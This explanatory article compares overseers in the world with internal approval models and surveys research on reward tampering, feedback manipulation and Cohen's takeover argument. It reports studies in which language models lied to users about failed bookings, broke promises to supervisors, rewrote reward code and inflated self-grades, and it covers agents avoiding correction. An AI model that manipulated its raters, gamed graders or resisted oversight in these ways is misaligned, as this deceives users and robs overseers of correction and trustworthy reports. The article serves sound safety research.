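# Overseers inside the world and oversight built into the objective

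## Two places to put an overseer

In AI safety, an overseer is a person, group or system whose approval should guide what an AI agent does. For example, a company may pay staff to rate a chatbot's answers, or a user may tell a digital assistant how satisfied they are. The agent's builder can bring this approval into its choice of actions in two basic ways. An *overseer in the world* gives verdicts during or after the agent's actions, and the agent tries to make those verdicts as high as possible. An *internal approval model* is a representation of the overseer's judgement that the agent uses to score plans before acting on any of them.

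The two arrangements differ when the agent can influence the overseer, even though a good internal model ought to agree with the person it represents. An agent can raise the overseer's later verdict by flattering them, frightening them or leaving things out. A plan to do this may still do badly by the overseer's present judgement, because few people approve in advance of being misled. Much of the research concerns how far this advantage of using present judgement holds up and what an agent loses by it.

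### Agents, rewards and the reward process

Researchers mostly state the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an *agent* takes *actions* to collect a numerical *reward*. At every time step $t$, the world is in some *state* $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The next state depends on the current state and that action, and a reward function converts each state into a number $R_t$. A standard agent chooses actions to maximize the expected sum of those numbers. This setup is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world as its running example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area, so two diamonds and one rock earn 1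 point per step.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish the *intended reward*, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed reward*, which the agent actually receives. Textbooks treat the two as the same. The observed reward is produced by the *reward process*, which consists of the reward function (usually a program on a nearby computer), the sensors that supply its inputs, and the feedback people use to train or correct it. When an overseer rates the agent's work, this process includes a person who reads what the agent writes and can change their mind.

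### Instrumental goals and causal influence diagrams

An instrumental goal is something worth bringing about for the sake of something else. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a definition in which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. A student facing an oral exam has an instrumental goal to know the material, and another to charm the examiner if charm can raise the grade.

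Causal influence diagrams let an analyst look for such goals without knowing much about the agent's inner workings. A diagram consists of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes (its utilities), and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable may causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

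Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work through the case of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly. It also affects the user's opinions, which affect clicks in their turn, so the diagram contains this chain:

posts → user's opinions → clicks

By their criterion, a diagram with one decision $D$ admits an instrumental goal to control a variable $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility $U$. The user's opinions lie on such a path, so the recommender may have a reason to shift them, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

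Formally, the agent has an incentive to control $X$ when $\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$ under every optimal policy. Here $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have under some decision $d$, while everything else followed the decision actually made. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains this with a thought experiment in which the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it through every other route. If the first copy can change the agent's utility, the agent has a reason to control $X$.

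The criterion can prove that an instrumental goal, such as manipulating the user, is absent, but it can't prove that one is present. If no path exists in the diagram, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If a path does exist, the diagram "admits" the incentive, which means that some system with that diagram has it. The system at hand may not, because an arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another. For example, this user might click out of habit, whatever their opinions, or the reward function might already give every state the top score, so that the agent has nothing to gain by interfering.

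Designers can therefore change a system's incentives by deleting paths. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts. Changes in the actual user's opinions then don't affect the reward. The recommender still has a reason to raise predicted clicks, so it still serves posts that the user would like. This only works if the predictor models the user as they were before earlier posts changed them, and the paper proposes training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered individually. *MONA* (2025), which develops a form of short-sighted training, bases its main result about incentives on the same path criterion.

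Some paths are fairly harmless. If a variable affects the agent's utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. An agent influences its overseer in this way when it asks a question so that it can use the answer to act better.

### Tampering, and gaming a badly written reward

*Reward tampering* is inappropriate influence by an agent on its own reward process, and its types differ in which part of that process the agent influences. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes what computes its reward. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that a capable game-playing agent could use it to maximize its score directly. In *feedback tampering*, the agent influences the reward function through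 the human feedback that trains or updates it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that gets higher ratings by making its user dependent on addictive games, because a dependent user's preferences are easier to predict and satisfy. In *input tampering*, the agent gives the reward function misleading information about the world without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

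In one version of the grid world, the agent can tamper with its reward function. One floor tile holds the reward for collecting a diamond and another holds the reward for a rock. Each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile, and visiting the user sets both to their intended values. The reward function starts out wrong, favouring rocks. A standard reward-maximizing agent sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds, which is neither the intended task nor the one it was initially given.

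Gaming a badly written reward is a different problem. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of litter it picks up, and the robot tips over the bin so it can pick up the same litter again. The robot has exploited the reward as written without changing the process that produces it. A better-written reward function would fix this, but it would help much less against an agent that can change the function or the mind of the person responsible for it.

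The border between gaming and tampering is somewhat blurred. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues at first exclude gaming from tampering, but later describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which false inputs cause the reward function to give the wrong reward. They also note that nobody can identify reward function tampering from the MDP alone. The two floor tiles count as a reward function only because the designer interprets them that way, and walking around the user counts as tampering only because the designer expects the agent not to do it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) divides the field differently, reserving "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for flaws it exploits in deployment. It counts sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as specification gaming.

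### One assistant, two plans

Diagrams can show whether an incentive exists, but, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge, they do not help in comparing the strength of different incentives. That comparison requires numbers. For example, an assistant might have to report to its overseer on a project and choose between an honest report and one that pressures the overseer, perhaps by implying that any doubts about the project would reflect badly on whoever raised them.

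| Plan | Real value | Rating recorded afterwards | Overseer's present judgement of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pressuring report | 2 | 10 | 1 |

An assistant that maximizes the recorded rating chooses pressure, because pressure earns a 10, 3 points more than the honest report's 7. The overseer loses 5 points of real value, while the record suggests that oversight is going better than ever. An assistant that uses the present judgement sends the honest report, because it scores pressure at 1, 6 points below the honest report's 7. This assistant may be just as shrewd and predict that pressure would earn a 10, but its score doesn't include that prediction.

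In the diagram for the rating-maximizer, a path runs from the report through the overseer's state of mind to the recorded rating. With an internal approval model, the utility is instead the model's score for the plan. The report still affects the overseer's state of mind, but no arrow leads from there to the utility. This is the same change as in the recommender's redesign, with an overseer in place of the user.

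Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes two families of agents that take this approach. Observation-utility agents score possible futures with their current utility function instead of predicting the score they will later receive. Approval-directed agents take the action their overseer would rate highest instead of planning to bring about high ratings.

The numbers favor the internal model because they depend on it correctly identifying pressure. If the model had given the pressuring report an 8, the assistant would have sent the report.

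### Location, version and influence

Describing an overseer as "inside" or "outside" an agent conflates three questions: where the overseer physically is, which version of the overseer's verdict counts, and whether the agent's action can change that verdict.

Every overseer is physically located in the world, and Kumar and colleagues built their simulator, REALab, around this fact. Standard reinforcement learning assumes secure feedback, meaning that the agent cannot tamper with the reward channel. REALab drops this assumption by storing feedback in physical objects that the agent can push, such as a pair of blocks whose relative position encodes the current reward. Pushing one block corrupts the reading temporarily. Pushing the other corrupts it permanently, because the system keeps writing new values relative to that block's old position. An internal approval model is also in the world,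 since it is a file on some machine, and an agent with access to that machine might alter it. The word "internal" refers to the model's role in the agent's calculation.

The same person can judge the same thing differently at different times, so it matters which version of them does the judging. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently values being shown such content at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would value it at +100. If the system adds up the verdicts Bob gives at each step, three rounds of conspiracy content yield −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and influencing Bob is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps. If only his final verdict counts, influence is the best policy even with a single step.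 If his initial verdict counts, the system leaves him alone unless he started out as a conspiracy theorist. In that case, the best policy is to keep him one and to convert him back if he drifts away.

A designer can also use a hypothetical verdict, such as what Bob would have thought had the system done nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this general sort and find that each one either can lead to undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often allows only inaction. An instruction to "use the overseer's judgement" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose judgement to use and from what time.

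Whether the agent can change the verdict that counts depends partly on timing. An action cannot alter a judgement that was already in force when the agent chose to act. This protects the present judgement in the assistant's calculation, and it can also protect a verdict in the world. If an examiner marks a written paper and seals the mark before meeting the candidate, the candidate's charm cannot change it. An internal approval model, however, is exposed if its designers later retrain it on ratings that the agent has influenced and the agent's score takes account of the result. Keeping the interaction short does not by itself prevent such influence. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that people must observe behaviour before they can evaluate it, so the agent can affect the reward through the human even in a single step.

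### Incentive and ability

The placement of the overseer shapes an agent's incentives. An agent's incentive to manipulate its overseer depends on what it would gain by succeeding, which is separate from whether it has the skill and access to succeed. A very persuasive agent may have nothing to gain from persuading its overseer, while a clumsy one may have strong reason to try and keep failing.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues concentrate on incentives because they expect barriers to fail eventually. A designer can isolate or encrypt the reward process, but a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, whereas an agent with no reason to tamper does not gain one merely by becoming more capable. The distinction is also useful for evidence about current models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment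 in which language models trained on increasingly gameable tasks rewrote their own reward functions less than 1% of the time, without having been trained to do so. According to the review, the ability is established, and the main uncertainty is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) notes that an agent with no systematic reason to affect some part of the world may still affect it as a side effect. For example, the assistant whose internal model mistakenly scores pressure at 8 gains nothing from changing its overseer's state of mind, but it still puts the overseer under pressure. Ward and colleagues distinguish an agent that tries not to influence people from one that simply does not try to influence them. Trying to prevent all influence creates its own problem, because if an agent is penalized for any departure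 from the preferences a user would otherwise have had, it has a reason to stop the user from developing new interests.

Ward and colleagues define manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. By that definition, an agent that does not try to change its overseer's mind is not manipulating anyone, whatever its side effects. A commenter on their post objected that covertness has no objective test, since almost anything can play on somebody's biases. This makes manipulation hard to measure, but it matters less for analyzing incentives, which depends on whether the agent can raise its score by influencing the overseer's mind, covertly or not.

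## Why an overseer in the world can become a target

An agent that seeks favorable verdicts from its overseer later has a reason to influence the overseer if this would make the verdicts more favorable. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues formalize this by letting the reward function change while the agent acts.

### A reward function the agent can change

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward function stays the same whatever the agent does. In the modified version, the reward is $R(S_t; \Theta)$, where $\Theta$ is a parameter that determines which states earn reward. The *intended parameter* $\Theta_*$ stands for the task the designer has in mind, and it never changes. The *implemented parameter* $\Theta_t$ is the one the reward process actually uses at time $t$. The observed reward $R_t$ and the intended reward $R_t^*$ are then:

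$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R_t^* = R(S_t; \Theta_*)$$

Between one time step and the next, the implemented parameter changes according to the probability distribution

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The formula includes the intended parameter because a user who knows what they want can correct a faulty reward function. It includes the state and the action because the agent can also affect the function, either directly or by influencing whether the user corrects it. The formula therefore covers both legitimate corrections and tampering. The designer expects the implemented function to end up matching the intended one under certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. The agent tampers if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

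The causal influence diagram for this process contains two routes from the agent's first action to its next reward:

$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$

$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$

The agent can earn reward through $S_2$ by changing the world, as the designer hoped, or through $\Theta_2$ by changing what counts as success. The parameter also carries over to later steps, so one change can raise every reward that follows. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude in their Claim 1 that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function.

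When a person's ratings are the reward, $\Theta_t$ includes the standards that person currently applies. The agent can change $\Theta_t$ by persuading the person to apply different standards, without modifying any code.

### One diamond and two rocks

The grid world with changeable reward values contains one diamond and two rocks. The observed reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

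The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the agent starts with these the wrong way round. Given that it can visit the user to have them corrected or flip either one itself, its main options work out as follows, once everything is in place:

| Plan | Diamond value | Rock value | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, collect the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
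| Avoid the user, collect both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond value, collect everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

The standard agent chooses the last of these, which earns it 3 points per step, three times what it would get for doing the task properly, while the intended reward is −1. The user's correction doesn't remove the incentive, because after a visit the agent can step on the rock tile and get the same 3 points.

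In the plan that is worst for the designer, the agent edits nothing and avoids the person who would have corrected it, as an assistant might keep finding reasons to postpone a review. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that this kind of incentive is very general. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, the possibility of a human override lowers its chances of reaching almost any goal, so it has some reason to make an override less likely. If the agent is uncertain about its goal, the incentive can reverse.

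Tampering takes time, so it also matters how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that flipping the tile and pushing the extra rocks delays the agent's first reward by $k$ steps, compared with visiting the user and fetching the diamond. If the agent would receive $N$ steps of reward without tampering, tampering yields more when $3(N-k) > N$, or $N > 1.5k$. With a delay of 20 steps, tampering is better for an agent that has more than 30 steps of reward ahead of it, but not for one that cares only about the next few rewards.

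Starting with the correct reward function wouldn't solve the problem. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents in a similar grid world where the function initially rewards diamonds, which is what the user wants. The agent can push around words that describe the reward, a mechanic taken from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Since there are more rocks than diamonds, the agent gets the most reward by pushing the reward word so that rocks count instead. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. It collected more reward than an agent that judged its plans by the current reward function, but did much worse at collecting diamonds, so a designer who monitored only the reward would have picked the wrong agent.

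### Why barriers and penalties may not last

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubt that barriers around the reward process will hold against a strong agent, though they don't prove that such barriers must fail. They argue that any non-trivial real-world task needs a very complex mechanism to determine whether the agent has completed it. That mechanism includes sensors, software and often people, and a defence has to hold at every point where the agent could influence the mechanism. A more capable agent can find more of these points and has just as much incentive to find them.

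A human overseer is especially hard to isolate from the agent because they have to see its work to rate it. Encryption can protect a stored rating from alteration, but it cannot prevent the agent's report from misleading the overseer.

Penalties have a different problem. Suppose the designer of the grid world deducted 10 points whenever the agent stepped on a tile. Tampering earns 2 points more per step than the honest plan, so the agent would recover the loss in five steps. The designer could instead try to make the penalty permanent, but as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out, the original reward function can't penalize the agent once a new one is in place.

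Designers can also penalize only the tampering they recognize. Abram Demski gives the example of training an AI on cases in which it manipulates the circuitry that delivers its reward, with those cases marked as bad. The AI could still manipulate the humans instead. The training may even make this relatively more attractive, since it penalizes only manipulating the circuitry.

### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

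Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue for a stronger conclusion than Claim 1 in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They find that an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations can never distinguish a message about that goal from what the message refers to. If people send the agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

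Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview with the paper's lead author, explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, and the number is never wrong. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The box is therefore an ideal overseer that nobody can flatter or deceive.

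Two models explain the agent's past rewards equally well. Its reward equals the number on the box under the *distal* model, and the number the camera sees under the *proximal* model, and these numbers have always matched. The agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No such test can refute the proximal model, because whatever the agent learns about its reward has to come through the camera.

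Cohen's argument has six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the distal model is vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, some plan would give it lasting control over its reward, and a sufficiently advanced agent would find that plan.
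6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible.

If the premises hold, up to and including the one that testing has little downside, the agent runs the test and adopts the proximal model. It can then best maximize the number the camera sees by making sure that nothing can ever interfere with it. People would resist this, and the last two premises imply that they would lose. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a competition for resources such as energy, in which the agent leaves people none for growing food.

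**Hypotheses about reward.** The premise looks weak for narrow systems, and Cohen accepts that a program can do some narrow tasks well without reasoning about what it should be trying to achieve. But an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out in its first few attempts what earns points in each one. Many economically valuable jobs are similar.

**Information and its cost.** A small calculation shows how the premises about planning and testing depend on the agent's horizon. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives the proximal model, $c$ the reward it loses by running the test, and $g$ the extra reward per step it could earn if it knew that the proximal model was right. Over $N$ steps, the test is worthwhile if

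$$p \cdot g \cdot N > c.$$

With $p = 0.01$, $g = 0.2$ and $c = 1$, the agent should run the test if more than 500 steps remain. If it optimizes only the next five rewards, the expected gain is 0.01, a hundredth of the cost. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't behave as the argument predicts. He has also designed an agent to violate the premise about rational planning, though he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would tend to produce agents that satisfy it.

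**Plausibility of the two models.** The premise that both models are plausible probably fails for a chess program. To consider the proximal model, the program would need to represent a planet with a computer that simulates chess games and that somebody could tamper with. The hypothesis that winning earns reward is far simpler. If $p$ were one in a billion in the calculation above, the test would be worthwhile only over more than five billion steps. But an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the proximal model with very little added complexity.

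One of the podcast's hosts asks whether designers could block the camera themselves a few times in training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would have to send this message somehow, for instance by pressing a button. The agent could then believe that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never gives it much weight. Cohen doesn't rule this out and would like people to investigate it.

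The other host suggests that the agent could more easily rewrite its own memory to always show the maximum reward. Cohen answers that people would notice and shut it down, so it would still have to secure its computer against them. It would then keep adding protection, because cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million is still an improvement. He also doubts that an agent too weak to take over the world would try something smaller, since that would only get it switched off.

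This last point seems much less convincing when the reward comes from a person's opinion. People will shut down an agent that covers a camera, but an overseer whom the agent has talked into approving has no reason to. The chain of possible models is also longer, because the reward might track the state of the world, what the overseer believes about the world, or what they type into the computer. An agent that targets the overseer's beliefs needs far less power than one that has to defend a camera against all of humanity. Cohen's catastrophic conclusion therefore requires the premise that total control is available, but ordinary manipulation of an overseer doesn't.

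The premise about beating weaker opponents is hard to dispute as stated, because it applies only where winning is possible. Defenders might try to change the odds by having other AI systems guard the reward process. Cohen objects that if the guards are also advanced reward-maximizers, the agent can offer to secure maximal reward for them too, and they have no reason to refuse. This objection depends on the guards having the same kind of objective as the agent, and a guard that didn't seek reward might well refuse.

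The argument depends on premises that designers can try to make false. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, including short-sighted agents, agents that imitate humans and risk-averse agents, and they raise concerns about each.

### Whether training produces agents that pursue reward

Everything so far assumes that the agent chooses its actions to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that training doesn't generally produce agents like this. His argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. On this view, reward shapes the agent, but the agent needn't want it or even know about it.

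Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later, the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It could now press the button itself, but this would mostly strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and nothing in its training has made it care about pressing buttons. If it cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it might make the robot stop caring about trash.

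Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans mostly pursue other things. And if reward always comes with a clean floor, selecting for reward also selects for cleaning floors. He accepts that some designs, such as the theoretical agent AIXI, explicitly maximize reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like them. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

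When a host of Hear This Idea raises Turner's objection, Cohen returns to the unfamiliar video games. He argues that an agent that does well at them has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and that it may be able to interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any human at getting reward without trying to get it. Cohen thinks that saying a chess program just wants to win is the same as saying it believes reward comes from winning. He prefers to talk about beliefs because this draws attention to the strong built-in bias the program would need to never consider that reward might come from something else.

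Demski agrees with Turner that agents don't seek reward by definition, and he thinks the claim that they do is a bad explanation of the danger. He thinks the problem is that training provides no feedback against models that do seek reward. A model that correctly represents the process supplying its feedback will predict that feedback at least as well as any equally competent rival. Trainers can therefore use reward to penalize a model for misunderstanding what they reward, but not for understanding it too well.

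Turner answers that the timing of rewards can shape an agent's goals in ways that their content can't. If an agent comes to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training, later rewards may do little to change what it cares about. Demski suspects, with low confidence, that the order of training matters less than this suggests, because a large network may contain something like all of the competing hypotheses from the start. Turner denies that a network chooses between hypotheses about the origin of its reward. Much of the dispute is about whether training is more like choosing the theory that best fits the evidence or more like strengthening existing habits.

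Language models have shifted this debate somewhat. They are trained on text about reward and AI training before any reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has acknowledged that he overlooked this in 2022. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still predicts that standard training won't spontaneously produce agents that put the reward signal ahead of the task.

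*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes a position between the two sides. Several different motives can lead to equally high reward. An agent might want reward itself, or it might want something in the distant future and seek reward so that its developers will deploy it. It might also have a set of narrower motives that together produce the same behavior. Reward alone can't determine which of these emerges, so the outcome also depends on which motives are simpler and on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Varied training tasks favor general motives like reward-seeking, because a set of narrow motives doesn't cover every new situation.

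The overseer's mistakes also create pressure toward reward-seeking. An agent with the intended motives earns as much reward as a reward-seeker when the overseer rewards exactly what the designer wants, but once the overseer makes mistakes, the reward-seeker can exploit them to earn more. Outside training, developers can partly address this by credibly offering the model high reward for a harmful act and seeing whether it accepts, although a model that cares more about being deployed than about its next reward might decline.

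Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues agree with Demski in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that training may have "no way to penalize" a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader. They therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether behaviour changed too. In one test, they used synthetic documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, that the grader rewards either finishing the task or honesty. A late version broke a promise to its supervisor 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when taught that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader rewards. It is weaker evidence about manipulation,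 because the models were following what they believed the grader rewards and had no opportunity to change it.

Even if Turner is right, an agent could learn to target its overseer without having any concept of reward. On his account, training strengthens whatever reliably goes along with reward, such as cleaning in the trash example. When the reward comes from a person's rating, it always goes along with that person's satisfaction, but it goes along with good work only when the person judges correctly. Such training could produce an agent that seeks its overseer's satisfaction as an end in itself, and flattery may be an easier way to get it than good work.

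## Language models that influence their raters

Developers train most chatbots partly on ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a program called a *reward model* learns to predict which one they would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, or have another language model rate the responses.

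A chatbot might influence any of these raters out of habit or according to a plan. As in Turner's account of reward, a habit can form even if the model has no beliefs about a rater. A model with a plan predicts that changing what the rater believes or wants will raise its ratings, and writes accordingly. A habit and a plan can produce identical text, but a change in the model's beliefs about its rater should affect planned influence much more than habitual influence, because the plan depends on those beliefs.

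### Two experiments from 2024

The rare cases of reward-rewriting mentioned earlier come from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), which reports 45 cases in 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. The models tampered with a program file, not with a person's mind, and *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that the file played no part in the actual training. Nobody had rewarded the models for editing it, so they had no specific habit of doing so, though a more general habit of gaming tasks might explain these cases.

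Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbots were therefore influencing programs that stood in for people. The main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. As a booking assistant, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and tended to mark it down for mentioning one. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage users' harmful wishes. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It then scored no differently from the original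 model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Training accounted for effects only one or two messages ahead, and a habit that varies with the kind of user would be enough to explain the results.

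### Human raters and wrong answers

Evidence about real people is scarcer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming problems, while the models got no better at either task. Programs supplied the reward during training, and these people judged the answers only afterwards. So the models learned a way of sounding right that also worked on these judges, but can't have learned the judges' particular weaknesses.

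Much of this result may come from faults in the training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the stories. The reward model therefore had no basis for scoring correctness, so the language model could not learn to answer correctly. With full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

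Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. But in their own follow-up test, when they cut the stories again and kept the newer model and the other changes, the pattern didn't return, even though accuracy stayed close to chance. They re-examined only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the study with people. Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial products.

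Data from ordinary use point the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations flagged as potentially disempowering, meaning roughly that they could leave users less able to judge or act for themselves. These conversations got a thumbs up from users more often than conversations in general did, and this held for every type of disempowerment in the study. The finding describes people's ratings and involved no training. It suggests that a developer who trained on such ratings would reward some of the conversations that serve users worst, whether or not the model had any plan to influence users.

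### Models that grade themselves

Some training methods ask a model to evaluate its own work. In the extreme case, the grade it gives itself becomes its reward. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* *Wireheading* is another name for manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

They begin with a short proof. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a top self-grade always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. An agent that always gives itself the top grade collects $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. An agent that works honestly once and then does whatever pays best collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

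$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}},$$

which is positive for every $\gamma$, including zero. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, tampering took time, so only a fairly far-sighted agent gained from it. Inflating a grade takes no time, so it benefits even an agent that cares about nothing beyond its next reward.

Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. In one condition, the model's self-grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself but was rewarded according to an outside measure of its work. A control group received the outside reward and did not grade itself.

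On summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while its actual score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. The average gap between grade and score was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Models whose grades didn't count toward reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so reward doesn't explain the whole gap on summaries. That figure may overstate their overconfidence, because the actual score measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary can score well below 1. The fall in Llama's actual score is harder to attribute to this flaw in the measure. Once reward stopped depending on the summary, training did nothing to keep the summary good. Mistral kept a score of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

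Here the model influenced its own grade, with no human or separate program involved. A habit of giving high grades is expected after 500 rounds in which high grades directly earned high reward, and the experiment cannot detect a plan. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't count as reward, for instance to influence whether developers deploy it.

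### Fooling an automated judge

A model judged by a separate model cannot simply give itself a high grade, but the judge can still be wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of good judgement. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges, and then had the large model score the results.

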